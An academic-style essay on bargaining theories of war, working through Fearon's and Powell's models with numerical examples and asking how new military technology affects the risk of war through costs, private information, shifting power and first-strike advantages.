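# Bargaining Theories of War and the Political Effects of Military Technology

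## Why war is a puzzle, and how technology enters it

The bargaining theory of war is a body of work in political science, much of it mathematical, on why states fight over things they could have settled by agreement. Its starting point is that war is wasteful. Two states that dispute a border or an island can each threaten force, but if they fight, they destroy people and wealth that both would rather have kept. Theorists therefore treat war as a failed negotiation and look for the cause of the failure.

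The theory bears on an older question, whether new weapons make war more likely. Bargaining theorists think a technology matters mainly through its effect on what rivals know about each other, what promises they can keep and what they would lose by fighting. They think it is mostly a mistake to focus on whether a weapon helps the attacker or the defender, which is the familiar approach. On their account, a weapon could transform the battlefield without changing the chance of war. A little arithmetic helps explain why they think so.

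### The inefficiency puzzle

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) put the puzzle in its standard form. Suppose two states fight for a year over a province and end by dividing it down the middle. They could have agreed to the same division on the first day and kept the soldiers, money and cities they lost in the war. If both knew beforehand that fighting would bring losses, why did they fight?

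The winner of a war may well think the prize was worth fighting for, but this doesn't solve the puzzle, because the winner would have preferred to get the prize without fighting and the loser would have preferred to give it up without fighting. Many scholars had regarded "wanted" wars of this kind as easy to explain, but Fearon objects that they explained only why force looked attractive. He makes the same objection to explanations from anarchy, the political scientist's word for the lack of any government above states. Anarchy explains why nothing stops a state from attacking, but not why a state would choose an option that both sides know to be wasteful.

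War could be explained simply if leaders are irrational, or if they collect the gains while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. Fearon grants that both matter in practice but sets them aside, because he argues that nobody can judge how much they explain without first knowing what rational leaders acting for a whole state would do. This is a sensible order of work, but the basic model therefore describes idealised states, and real governments may behave differently.

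### From Schelling to the textbooks

The idea is much older than 1995. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1960 that most "conflict situations are essentially bargaining situations", and *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) traces the formal work on war back at least that far. The historian Geoffrey Blainey added in 1973 that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength." Bargaining fails if both sides expect to win, because neither will give way.

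Fearon kept Blainey's insight that wars begin when states disagree about their relative strength, but corrected it in two ways. First, Blainey attributed the disagreement to national moods and self-deception, which makes his theory one of irrationality, while Fearon wanted to explain how rational governments could disagree. Second, agreement about strength is not enough for peace, because a state may judge its rival's army correctly and still misjudge how much the rival is willing to suffer.

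Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, argue that the bargaining theory has since displaced its predecessor. In the traditional picture, as they describe it, states fight for gain, and finding the motive is enough to explain a war. In the new picture, a conflict of interest is necessary for war but never sufficient, because most pairs of states, including some with real quarrels, do not fight. Lake and Wan compare the change to the Copernican revolution, though they grant that it matters less. As confirmation, they say that the new model has replaced the old one in widely used textbooks, but Lake co-wrote the textbook they cite.

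That is thin evidence. The theory's spread to civil wars, insurgencies, terrorism and the ending of wars, which they also describe, is better. Johnson (2026), in *How Is Going to War Like Buying a Car?*, a primer for military and foreign policy professionals, is more reserved. Johnson considers the model popular enough that officers should understand it but "not unanimously embraced", and reports a dispute over whether it explains the American escalation in Vietnam. Bargaining can safely be called the leading approach among scholars who model war formally, but the evidence doesn't quite support calling it the dominant view of war in general.

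### The bargaining range

Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 1, which they can divide any way they like. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. A would win with probability 0.6, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1.

War is worth 0.5 to A, which has a 0.6 chance of getting 1, minus the cost of 0.1. It is worth 0.3 to B, which has a 0.4 chance of getting 1, minus the same cost. So A prefers any settlement that gives it more than 0.5, and B prefers any settlement that leaves it more than 0.3, which means any that gives A less than 0.7. Both sides therefore prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to fighting. This set of peaceful settlements is called the bargaining range.

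The two war values add up to 0.8, while the territory is worth 1. The two states would lose the remaining 0.2 by fighting, but they can share it if they settle.

In general, let p be A's chance of winning, cA and cB the two costs, and x the share that A gets in a settlement. In the simplest case, where each state values a share at exactly its size:

- A prefers peace when x > p − cA.
- B prefers peace when 1 − x > 1 − p − cB, which is the same as x < p + cB.

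The range runs from p − cA to p + cB. Its width is cA + cB, so there is always some room for a deal as long as war costs anything at all. (If p is close to 0 or 1, part of the range falls off the end of the scale, since nobody can hold more than all of the territory, but some of it always remains.)

In Fearon's model, the cost terms measure the harm of war relative to how much the state values what it could win. A government that cares little about the disputed territory therefore has a high cost even if it expects few casualties. One that cares a great deal has a low cost and so high resolve, meaning that it will accept a lot of harm and risk for the territory.

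The result rests on three assumptions, none of which Fearon thinks especially strong. First, there is a true probability of victory, and both states know this, even if they estimate it differently. Second, neither state likes gambling for its own sake, so neither would turn down half the territory for a coin toss over all of it, though Fearon allows that Hitler may have been an exception. Third, the states can divide the prize.

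Some prizes, such as a throne or a holy site, seem impossible to divide. Fearon accepted that an indivisible prize could in principle leave no settlement that both sides prefer to war. Powell answered that the rivals could draw lots, with each side's chance of winning the draw equal to its chance of winning a war, and both would avoid the destruction of fighting. He therefore saw the obstacle as a commitment problem, because whoever loses the draw may refuse to hand over the prize.

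### A stronger weapon and the same reason for peace

If A acquires a better weapon, in full view of B, that raises A's chance of winning, p, from 0.6 to 0.8 and leaves the costs unchanged, war becomes worth 0.7 to A and 0.1 to B. The bargaining range then runs from 0.7 to 0.9. It has moved up by 0.2, but its width is unchanged because p is part of both ends and cancels when we subtract the lower end from the upper.

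Suppose that A held 0.6 of the territory before the weapon arrived. At the old odds, A had no reason to fight for more, since war was worth only 0.5 to it. At the new odds, war is worth 0.7 to A, and its threat to attack becomes credible. B can expect only 0.1 from fighting, so it does much better to give A another 0.1 of the territory and keep 0.3. That concession is just enough to make A indifferent between peace and war. B loses land because of the weapon, but the two states still have no reason to fight, because peace saves the 0.2 that a war would destroy.

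The states could settle anywhere in the range. If A can seize land and dare B to respond, as in one of Fearon's models, A takes 0.9, the top of the range. If B can instead offer the smallest concession that prevents war, A gets 0.7. Where the settlement falls within the range matters a lot to B but doesn't affect the chance of war.

Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, obtained the same result in a richer game, where the two states trade offers with no time limit and either can answer an offer by attacking. As long as each knows the other's payoffs, the satisfied state concedes just enough to appease the dissatisfied one, and bargaining never ends in war, however lopsided their strength. The game also clarifies a long debate over whether an even balance of power is safer than a lopsided one. When A grows stronger, B becomes more willing to accept any given demand,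 as defenders of lopsided power had stressed, but A also demands more, as defenders of an even balance had stressed. Neither effect produces a war when payoffs are known, so power affects who gains more in a settlement, "but not the probability of war", as Lake and Wan put it.

Statistical studies of that dispute had produced conflicting results by the time Powell reviewed them. Siverson and Tennefoss found an even balance safer, Kim and Moul found the opposite, and Maoz, like Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman, found no significant relation. These mixed results are roughly what one would expect if relative strength did not matter by itself, but they are weak support for that view because poor measurement could also produce them. Powell suggested that the studies had mostly failed to control for how the states had already divided the benefits between them.

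The arithmetic in the example assumed that B could see the weapon and that each side knew what fighting would cost the other. When Powell let the states hide their costs, the chance of war was zero as long as the division of territory matched the division of strength, and it generally rose as the two diverged. A new weapon can create such a mismatch. Lake and Wan's statement therefore holds in the ideal case but is too strong when governments keep secrets.

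### What technology can change

Relative strength is only one of the quantities in the model that a new technology can alter. It can also alter what fighting costs, what each side knows, how fast strength shifts, and how much a state gains by striking first. Only the last three can bring rational states to war. (Whether the technology itself sets these quantities, or the politics around it does, is a separate dispute.)

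The effect of costs is the easiest to work out, because the width of the range is the sum of the two sides' costs. Suppose that cheap unmanned weapons cut the cost of war from 0.1 to 0.02 for each side, with A's chance of winning still at 0.6. The range shrinks from 0.5–0.7 to 0.58–0.62. Both sides still prefer some settlements to war, so lower costs do not cause war by themselves, but Fearon suggests that other obstacles to a deal may be harder to overcome when the range is small. Very destructive weapons widen the range. With a cost of 0.4 to each side, A would accept anything above 0.2, and B would give up nearly everything before it fought.

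Private information is what a state knows about its own strength or resolve that its rival does not. If A develops the weapon from the earlier example in secret, its chance of winning rises to 0.8, but B still believes it is 0.6. A will then accept no less than 0.7, and B will concede no more than 0.7. Given what each side believes, the bargaining range has shrunk to a single point, and it would disappear if the secret weapon were any better.

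A cannot convince B just by saying it has the weapon, because B knows that A would gain from saying so even if the weapon did not exist. Showing B how the weapon works might settle the doubt, but it might also help B counter the weapon. Fearon's main addition to Blainey is that ignorance alone cannot explain a war between rational states, since both would gain from clearing it up. The explanation must also include whatever keeps them from doing so, and models of war from hidden strength and resolve are built on this idea.

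New technology can also produce disagreement without any secrets. Fearon notes that military analysts in different countries may disagree about what a technology will do in battle because the world is complicated. He treats this as bounded rationality, a limit on people's ability to reason through hard problems, which places it outside the strict theory. Yet it may be more common than disagreement caused by secrets. If secret capabilities often decided wars, leaders who met a firm rival should sometimes have concluded that their own chances were worse than they had thought, but Fearon knew of no clear case. Honest disagreement about a weapon's effect seems especially likely when nobody has yet used it in a real war.

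The speed at which strength shifts also matters. A weapon that B knows A already has only changes the terms of a deal, but one that A will have next year can be much more dangerous, because B can expect A to demand more once it is ready. A might gladly promise not to, if that would prevent an attack now, but no court or police force exists to enforce the promise. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one side would later gain by breaking it. If the coming shift is large enough compared with the cost of war, B may prefer to fight now, while its odds are better. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts of power underlie several kinds of war that earlier writers had treated separately.

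An advantage from striking first creates a distinct commitment problem. Suppose that whichever state attacks first is much more likely to win. A peaceful settlement must then give each state at least as much as it could expect from a surprise attack. Those two amounts may add up to more than the territory available, because each assumes that the state receiving it would strike first. Both states would still be better off if neither attacked, but neither can trust the other to hold back. Models of war based on commitment problems show how large the first-strike advantage must be before no settlement can hold.

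### The older view that easy attack brings war

Both before and since the arrival of bargaining theory, scholars who wrote about weapons and war mostly asked about the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to take territory compared with holding it, given the technology available. The Belfer Center's *Offense, Defense, and War*, a collection of work for and against the idea, lists geography and technology among the factors that set the balance. In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) states the central claim that "war is far more likely when conquest is easy". Van Evera lists ten ways in which easy conquest leads to war, and tests the claim on ancient China and on Europe and the United States since 1789.

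The idea has been influential among realists, who explain world politics by the distribution of power among states. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) suggests this may be because the number of great powers changes slowly, so realists who want to explain why some periods are more warlike than others need a factor that varies more.

Fearon distinguishes three things that "attack is easier" can mean, each with a different effect on bargaining. It may mean that a state has better odds if it attacks than if it waits for the enemy to attack. This advantage from striking first can cause war. It may mean that attacking takes fewer lives and resources than defending, which narrows the bargaining range but does not eliminate it. Or it may mean that wars become more decisive, with total victory and total defeat both more likely and stalemate less likely. A government that cares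 above all about survival could accept a war likely to end near the present border, but it would be far more afraid of one likely to end with the capture of either side's capital. In this last sense, an advantage for the attacker can make war less attractive to both sides and peace easier to keep.

The outbreak of war in 1914 is the standard example of leaders believing that offense had the advantage. Fearon points out that Europe's governments had lived at peace with the same military technology before July of that year, so the technology cannot by itself explain why war came that summer and not earlier. It may have made the crisis harder to settle, and Fearon thinks that offensive advantages do make other causes of war worse by narrowing the bargaining range.

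The two camps disagree only about whether easy conquest in itself makes war more likely. Van Evera, in *Causes of War*, gives five conditions that raise the risk: false optimism about the outcome, a first-strike advantage, fluctuating relative power, conquests that make further conquests possible, and easy conquest. False optimism is Blainey's disagreement about strength. First-strike advantages and fluctuating power are the two commitment problems just described. The condition about conquests that make others possible is closely related to Fearon's argument about territory that makes its owner stronger. Van Evera adds that all of these conditions except false optimism are rare today, but that policymakers often believe in them anyway, so much of the danger comes from what leaders think about weapons and less from the weapons themselves.

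The offence-defence balance can still matter in formal models that include the cost of arming, which the basic model leaves out. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, two states choose how heavily to arm and then decide whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small, cheap force is enough to deter. As the advantage moves towards the attacker, their welfare first falls and then recovers, which contradicts the usual assumption that a better attack always leaves states worse off. But war is still likely in the model when the attacker's advantage is high, which is consistent with Van Evera's view.

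## Models of war from hidden strength and resolve

A government could ask its rival how strong or determined it is, so Fearon looks for what stops states from sharing this information. In most models of this kind, the obstacle is that a state can get a better deal by lying.

### Why states do not believe each other

If claiming to be strong wins concessions, weak and strong states will both do it, so a rival learns nothing from the claim. Fearon proves more generally that if messages do not directly affect either state's payoffs, and the state making demands does not choose among them at random, it will make the same demand whatever its rival says. The risk of war is then the same as if neither state had spoken.

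Fearon's main illustration is the crisis of July 1914. Germany had secretly endorsed Austria's plan to crush Serbia, and Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador on 21 July that Russia would not accept military action against the Serbs. The warning was sincere, but Russia would have said the same if it had been bluffing, and the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, hid how firmly Germany supported Austria because he did not want to look like the aggressor, and for the same reason he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. Fearon thinks the British foreign secretary may therefore have seen no need for a strong warning until 29 July, when Austria and Germany could no longer back down easily.

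To convince a rival of its strength or resolve, a state needs to send a costly signal, an action that a weaker or less willing state would not take. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, and making public commitments that voters would punish a leader for breaking. By this reasoning, a rival should learn little about a state's resolve from the loss of an unmanned aircraft, though scholars dispute this. Costly signals reduce a rival's doubt but may not make war less likely. Mobilisation is convincing largely because it creates a real risk of war, and states that take such risks to prove their resolve will sometimes end up at war.

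### The gamble on a low offer

Even if A can prove nothing, B could keep the peace by offering enough to satisfy the strongest A it might be facing. But B would often concede more than it needed to. Powell describes B's problem as a risk-return trade-off in which a larger offer is more likely to be accepted but leaves B with less if it is.

In Powell's set-up, war destroys a fraction of the territory's value. Suppose the territory is worth 1 and war destroys 20% of that value. A holds so little of the territory that it would rather fight than leave things as they are. B makes one offer, which A can accept or answer with war. A would win with probability 0.4 if it is weak and 0.7 if it is strong, and B thinks the two are equally likely.

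A weak A can expect 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 from fighting, and a strong A can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. (Assume that A accepts an offer that exactly matches what it expects from war.) B has two sensible choices:

- If B offers 0.56, A accepts whether it is weak or strong, and B keeps 0.44.
- If B offers 0.32, a weak A accepts and B keeps 0.68. A strong A fights, and B then has a 0.3 chance of winning a territory worth 0.8, which is worth 0.24. The average of 0.68 and 0.24 is 0.46.

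B does slightly better with the low offer, so it makes that offer and war occurs half the time. B knows the odds and would make the same choice again, so it hasn't miscalculated. If it had known A's strength, it would have offered 0.32 or 0.56 and there would have been no war.

The comparison is easier to see in terms of what B stands to gain and lose by being mean. If A is weak, the low offer saves B 0.24. If A is strong, it costs B 0.2, because a strong A ends up with 0.56 either way and everything that the war destroys comes out of B's share. Let s be the chance that A is strong, d the fraction that war destroys, and pW and pS the weak and strong A's chances of winning. B then gambles when

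(1 − s) × (pS − pW) × (1 − d) > s × d.

With the numbers above, B gambles as long as it thinks the chance of facing a strong A is below about 55%.

Better intelligence could narrow the possibilities, so that B knows A's chance of winning is either 0.5 or 0.6. A would accept 0.40 in the first case and 0.48 in the second. An offer of 0.48 is sure to succeed and leaves B with 0.52, while an offer of 0.40 gives B only 0.46 on average. B therefore offers 0.48, and there is peace. A's average chance of winning is 0.55 in both versions of the example, so the balance of power is the same. A new weapon that had the opposite effect, widening B's estimate from 0.5 or 0.6 to 0.4 or 0.7, would raise the chance of war from zero to one half without making A any stronger on average.

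Less destructive war has a similar effect. If fighting destroys only 5% of the prize, a low offer saves B 0.285 when A is weak and loses it just 0.05 when A is strong. B will make the low offer even if it thinks A is 85% likely to be strong, although at that probability the two offers are almost equally good. War then occurs 85% of the time. Less destructive fighting does not cause war when both sides have complete information, but here it makes B much more willing to risk war.

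### Whether both sides must expect to win

In Blainey's account of war, both governments expect to win, which scholars call mutual optimism. There is evidence of such confidence in 1914, when both Russia's French allies and its German enemies celebrated after Russia ordered general mobilisation (Debs 2020, *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*).

It is harder to explain how two rational governments could both be so optimistic, because a government that sees its rival preparing to fight should wonder what the rival knows. In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) prove that if war happens only when both sides prefer it to a settlement, and both can see it coming, then mutual optimism cannot cause rational states to fight. Each state would treat the other's willingness to fight as a sign that its own hopes were too high.

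Slantchev and Tarar (2011) object that the proof lets either state keep the peace by declining to fight, which no state can do when its rival prefers war. They think optimism leads to war through the gamble on a low offer and through costly signals, and the worked example supports them. A strong A puts its chance of winning at 0.7. B, which doesn't know whether A is strong, puts its own chance at 0.45. The two estimates add up to 1.15, so the states are jointly too optimistic. Yet B would rather concede up to 0.64 than fight, and a strong A would settle for 0.56, so both prefer any deal between those values to war. They fight because B offers less than 0.56 in the hope that A is weak enough to accept.

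The war of 1904 between Russia and Japan seems to fit a model of hidden strength better than one of mutual overconfidence. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty, and only if it attacked at once. Russia refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria because it did not think Japan would dare to fight. Japan's estimate was more accurate because it had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew more about how a decade of reform had improved its own army. Fearon points out that Japan could not simply announce that its army was good, since the Russians would have had no reason to believe it.

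### Doubt about costs and doubt about strength

The worked example gives B one offer and no chance to improve it. Small changes to the order of moves can remove the gamble. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, therefore looked for results that hold under every bargaining procedure in which either side can reject a deal and fight, with any number of rounds and with or without a mediator.

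Fey and Ramsay use the revelation principle, a theorem from economics, to reach conclusions about all bargaining procedures without having to list them. Under this principle, any outcome of a complicated procedure is also the outcome of a simple one in which each side reports its private information and has no reason to lie. So if no such simple procedure can guarantee peace, no procedure can.

Their main finding is that whether war can always be avoided depends on what the states are unsure about. Suppose both know that A would win with probability 0.6, but neither knows how much the other minds the costs of war. An arbitrator could propose that A take 0.6 of the territory and B take 0.4. Both would accept, whatever their costs, because war would give each the same share on average, minus the costs of fighting. So when only costs are hidden, there is a procedure that always prevents war.

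The drawback of such a procedure is that determined and reluctant states must expect the same share. If determined states got more, reluctant ones would pretend to be determined. Fey and Ramsay conclude that a state can profit from its resolve only where there is some risk of war. They call doubt about costs "relatively benign", which seems right as a comparison, but a government that expects to gain from its resolve has good reason to refuse the arbitrator.

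Doubt about who would win is harder to deal with, because A's hidden strength affects what both sides can expect from fighting. In the earlier example, A wins with probability 0.4 or 0.7, equally likely. If war destroys 20% of the prize, a strong A needs at least 0.56, and B, with an average chance of 0.45, values war at 0.36. An arbitrator could give A 0.6 and prevent the war that B's own offer would have risked. If war destroys only 5%, a strong A needs 0.665 and B expects about 0.43 from fighting. Together they need more than the whole prize. A procedure that gives a weak A less can't solve this, because a weak A would claim to be strong.

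Fey and Ramsay prove that, in general, no procedure can guarantee peace when the combined cost of war falls below a threshold, which depends on how widely the two sides' possible strengths are spread. An outside power could still secure peace by paying the two sides to settle. In the example, it would have to add about 9% of the territory's value, but in other cases the payment needed may approach the full value of what is in dispute.

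Fey and Ramsay's example of doubt about resolve is Britain in the 1930s, which was fairly well informed about German armaments but unsure how far Hitler would go. In 1973, by contrast, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would fight, but did not know how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts. An untested weapon mostly creates doubt about strength, as in 1973, so if Fey and Ramsay are right, new technology tends to add the more dangerous kind of uncertainty.

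### Weapons that lose their value once shown

Some kinds of strength are easy to prove. In September 1862, during the American Civil War, a Confederate army of about 24,000 surrounded a small Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky. The Union commander, John Wilder, had already refused several demands to surrender and suspected another bluff. A Confederate general let him ride along the lines and count the guns, and Wilder surrendered without a battle. Lindsey (2015) tells this story in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* because standard models exclude this kind of proof. If strong states could always prove their strength this easily, they would, rivals would assume that anyone who refused was weak, and hidden strength would never cause a war.

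According to Lindsey, states often refuse to reveal their strength because an enemy who knows what is coming can prepare for it. Suppose A has a secret weapon that gives it a 0.7 chance of winning against an unprepared B, but only 0.5 once B has seen it and adjusted its defences. War again destroys 20%. If A keeps the secret and fights, it can expect 0.56. If A shows the weapon, each side's value for war becomes 0.4, and if they split the savings from peace evenly, as Lindsey assumes, A gets 0.5. So if B, unaware of the weapon, offers less than 0.56, A will fight, even though it could have proved its strength simply by showing the weapon.

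Weak states also have a reason to hide their capabilities. In 1943 the Allies planned to invade Sicily and had no realistic alternative, but they led Germany to believe that a large army was ready to attack Greece. Germany overestimated their options and moved forces away from Sicily. In Lindsey's model, war can therefore result from too much fear of a rival as well as too little. The frightened state may offer concessions, but its rival may still gain more by fighting a badly prepared opponent.

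*Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long 2019/20) considers how governments handle this choice over years of peacetime rivalry. A capability wins no concessions while the rival doesn't know about it, but it may soon stop working once revealed. Hidden access to an enemy's computer networks is an extreme case. Green and Long find that states are more likely to reveal a capability if it can be duplicated and if the rival may be unable to counter it. They study American efforts to track Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War, when both governments repeatedly had to reconsider what to reveal.

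Holmes, a naval strategist, objects in *Article Review 145* (2020) that states can reveal part of a capability and hide the rest. A navy can demonstrate that it can hit ships at long range while hiding the technical details an enemy would need to stop it. This is true of some weapons, but not of those where an enemy who learns that the weapon exists also learns what to look for. Holmes also gives a reason to doubt that displays are very informative. Soviet warships looked formidable because they carried their missiles and antennae on deck. American ships were better but looked feeble because they kept their missiles inside the hull, so foreign governments that judged by appearances would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

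States may also create private information by arming in secret. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) model two states that start with no private information and can arm before they bargain. They find that each state has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about how much it has armed, even though this uncertainty creates a risk of war.

To see why, suppose that A in the worked example starts weak and can secretly become strong at a cost of 0.06. If B were sure that A had armed, it would offer 0.56, and A could stay weak, save the 0.06 and still collect the 0.56. If B were sure that A had not armed, it would offer 0.32, and A would do better to arm and fight. So B cannot remain sure either way. In the stable outcome, A arms about 55% of the time and B offers 0.56 three times in four, which leaves about a 14% chance of war. By Lindsey's account, Meirowitz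 and Sartori also find that bargaining ends peacefully if states can reveal their capabilities perfectly, so the danger in their model comes from arms that a state can build in secret.

### Knowledge too scattered to share

If hidden information starts wars, fighting should help end them, because battles show who is strong. This prediction fits most interstate wars better than civil wars. Powell reports that 78 interstate wars between 1816 and 1985 lasted about fifteen months on average, while 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 went on for at least five years. Fearon argued in later work that after a few years of insurgency both sides understand each other's capabilities and resolve quite well, so hidden information can't explain why they keep fighting.

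Wood (2018), in *The enemy votes*, disagrees, citing the improvised bombs used in Afghanistan and Iraq. Knowledge of how to make and use them was spread among many local makers, who each knew what materials were available and what might work against nearby patrols. No insurgent leader, however honest, could have gathered all this knowledge and taken it to a negotiation. Much of it did not exist before the war, because nobody had a reason to look for military uses of household goods. Each time American forces found a countermeasure, the makers had a reason to invent something else, so fighting created new uncertainty as it resolved the old.

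Wood's figures show that the insurgents discovered their own strength slowly. Bomb attacks in Afghanistan that killed or injured someone rose from 36 in 2004 to 820 in 2009, and bombs did not overtake ambushes as the preferred form of attack until April 2008, more than six years into the war. Wood argues that if the Taliban had known in 2001 what such bombs could do, they would not have begun with a conventional defence, which collapsed within two months. When the American general in charge of countering the bombs took over in late 2007, his predecessor had told him that the work on jamming was finished. Two years later he explained to Congress why the work had cost close to $1 billion in some years and still had to continue.

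This is good evidence that capabilities can keep changing during a war, but much weaker evidence that the changes prevented a settlement. Wood does not show that the Taliban and the coalition would have made a deal if they had agreed about the bombs. Wood's argument also depends on the two sides forming different estimates of how well a weapon will work, perhaps because one has seen more than the other. If both are uncertain but their estimates match, they can bargain over the average outcome and, in the model, have no reason to fight. The argument applies mainly to insurgencies, since regular armies use standard equipment that rivals can assess more easily.

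### Britain in 1939

Powell's most serious objection to informational explanations concerns the Second World War. In the standard models, a state that knows exactly what its rival wants will always concede it, so learning more about an opponent should make peace easier. Powell argues that in 1939 learning more made peace harder.

The informational account fits much of the 1930s well. Britain did not know how much Hitler wanted, so it and France made growing concessions, hoping that one would be enough. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, Britain became increasingly sure that nothing it was willing to give would satisfy him, and it fought for that reason. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's designs on the east that he did not "see any way of accommodating him".

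A defender of the informational account can reply that Germany was still uncertain about Britain, and Powell himself presents strong evidence for this. On 22 August Hitler told his commanders that the West would probably not intervene. On 25 August he ordered the attack on Poland, then cancelled it within four hours after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with the Poles and that Italy was not ready to fight. On the eve of the invasion he still expected Britain and France to stay out. Powell concedes that if Hitler had known Britain would fight, nobody can be sure he would have invaded that week, and Powell doubts that he would have provoked the crisis in the spring. So hidden resolve may well explain why the war came in 1939.

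Powell denies that Hitler's uncertainty about British and French resolve explains why there was a war at all. He notes that Hitler had said in 1937 that he meant to win territory in Europe by 1943–45 at the latest, and that in the summer of 1940 Hitler attacked Britain because it was standing firm, when he could no longer have had much doubt about its resolve. The attack on Britain is less decisive evidence than Powell suggests, because France had fallen by then, and a willingness to fight an isolated Britain does not show that Hitler would knowingly have chosen to fight both countries a year earlier. Informational accounts are also hard to rule out by logic alone, as Powell admits, because bargaining models with private information can be made to produce almost any behaviour, but this flexibility does not count in their favour.

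However, the objection seems right about Britain. Even with more information about Hitler, Halifax would have had no deal to offer, because conceding territory would have made Germany stronger, and Britain could not rely on any German promise to demand nothing more.

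## Models of war from promises that cannot be kept

A commitment problem like Britain's in 1939 can arise even without a leader like Hitler, between two states that know each other's strength and costs exactly and would both prefer peace. In the simplest case, whoever attacks first has better odds of winning.

### The advantage of striking first

Fearon compares such states to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, at no risk to himself, but would rather leave the other alone than face him in a gunfight. They could agree to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff neither can trust the other to keep the agreement. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often cooperate by threatening to punish a cheat next time, but here the victim would be dead and unable to carry out the threat.

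For states, let pf be A's chance of winning if it attacks first, and ps its chance if B attacks first. A will keep the peace only if its share of the territory, x, is at least pf − cA. B will keep the peace only if A's share is no more than ps + cB. Some share satisfies both only if

pf − ps ≤ cA + cB.

The left side is the first-strike advantage, and the right side is the combined cost of war.

Suppose A and B are dividing a territory worth 1, and war would leave each side 0.1 worse off. If A would win with probability 0.6 by attacking and 0.45 if attacked, A will accept no less than 0.5 and B will let it have up to 0.55, so a narrow range of divisions can keep the peace. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, A will accept no less than 0.6 and B will let it have no more than 0.5, so no division can keep the peace. Yet if both attacked at once and A then had a 0.55 chance of winning, war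 would be worth only 0.45 to A and 0.35 to B. Both would do better by giving A 0.55 of the territory and B 0.45, but they cannot rely on that division because A could expect 0.6 from attacking first, and B could expect 0.5.

Less costly attacks and more decisive wars, the other two meanings of an offensive advantage, do not create this problem. If A wins with probability 0.6 whoever moves first, and attacking costs each side only 0.05, the bargaining range still runs from 0.55 to 0.65. More decisive wars can even widen the range, because governments that care most about survival fear them.

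Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage is often large enough to rule out every settlement, and he finds no sign that leaders reasoned this way even in 1914. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006) give further reason for doubt, because surprise often decides a battle but seldom a whole war. Neither Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 nor Egypt and Syria's on Israel in 1973 decided the war. A smaller advantage can still do harm by narrowing the bargaining range. In the example that left room for peace, it cut the range's width from 0.2 to 0.05, leaving little margin for error when a government is also guessing at its rival's strength.

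Some scholars describe preemption differently, as a situation in which neither state wants to attack a peaceful rival but each would attack if it expected the other to. Fearon thinks two governments in this situation could usually avoid war by talking, since both want the same outcome.

### The peace that a declining state fears

Fearon considers preventive motives more common than preemptive ones. To model them, suppose that the territory yields a benefit of 1 in every period, forever. Both states discount the future by a factor δ between 0 and 1, so a benefit next period is worth δ times the same benefit today. Permanent possession of the whole territory is worth 1/(1 − δ). In each period A demands a share, and B accepts or fights. The winner of a war keeps the whole territory from then on. A would win a war today with probability p1, and a war in any later period with a higher probability,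 p2.

B can work out whether to attack now as follows.

1. From the next period on, A will demand as much as B will bear. War would then be worth (1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − cB to B, so A will leave B with exactly that.
2. The most A can do to prevent an attack today is to let B have the whole territory for one period, which is worth 1. Any more generous promise about later periods is one that A will want to break. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + δ[(1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − cB] to B.
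3. Fighting today is worth (1 − p1)/(1 − δ) − cB to B.
4. B attacks if fighting today is worth more than peace. Multiplying both amounts by (1 − δ) and collecting terms gives

δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)².

Suppose δ is 0.9, p1 is 0.3 and cB is 2. Permanent possession of the whole prize is then worth 10, and war costs B a fifth of that. The right side of the condition is 0.02, so B attacks if A's chance of winning will rise above about 0.356 in one step. If it will rise to 0.7, fighting today is worth 5 to B, while peace is worth at most 1.9. If it will rise only to 0.35, peace can be worth 5.05, and B has no reason to attack.

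In this model the two states agree completely about who is stronger, now and later, so war does not result from the disagreement about strength that Blainey describes. A need not be aggressive either, since any government in its position would ask for more once it could get more. B fears the peace terms it will have to accept, not an attack by A. Fearon illustrates this with the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to have a great deal of bargaining power over Washington.

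B also has a commitment problem. If B could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept larger demands, A would gain nothing from its new strength, and B would not need to attack today. But both states know that when next year comes, B will prefer to give way.

### Why speed matters

A's chance of winning can still rise from 0.3 to 0.7 without a war if it rises slowly enough. Applying the condition in each period gives the highest level that A can safely reach at each step: about 0.356, 0.417, 0.486, 0.562, 0.647 and 0.741. So A can reach 0.7 in six steps. The early steps have to be the smallest because B is strongest then and expects a lot from war, so holding everything for one period is not much better for B than what it could win by fighting. Six equal steps would lead to war at the first step, which would take A to 0.367, above the limit of 0.356. Eight equal steps of 0.05 would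 pass in peace.

Peace on these terms requires large early concessions from A. Suppose A's chance of winning a war rises through 0.35, 0.41, 0.47, 0.54 and 0.62 to 0.7. In each of the six periods before it reaches 0.7, A must leave B at least nine-tenths of the territory. After that, A takes nine-tenths for itself.

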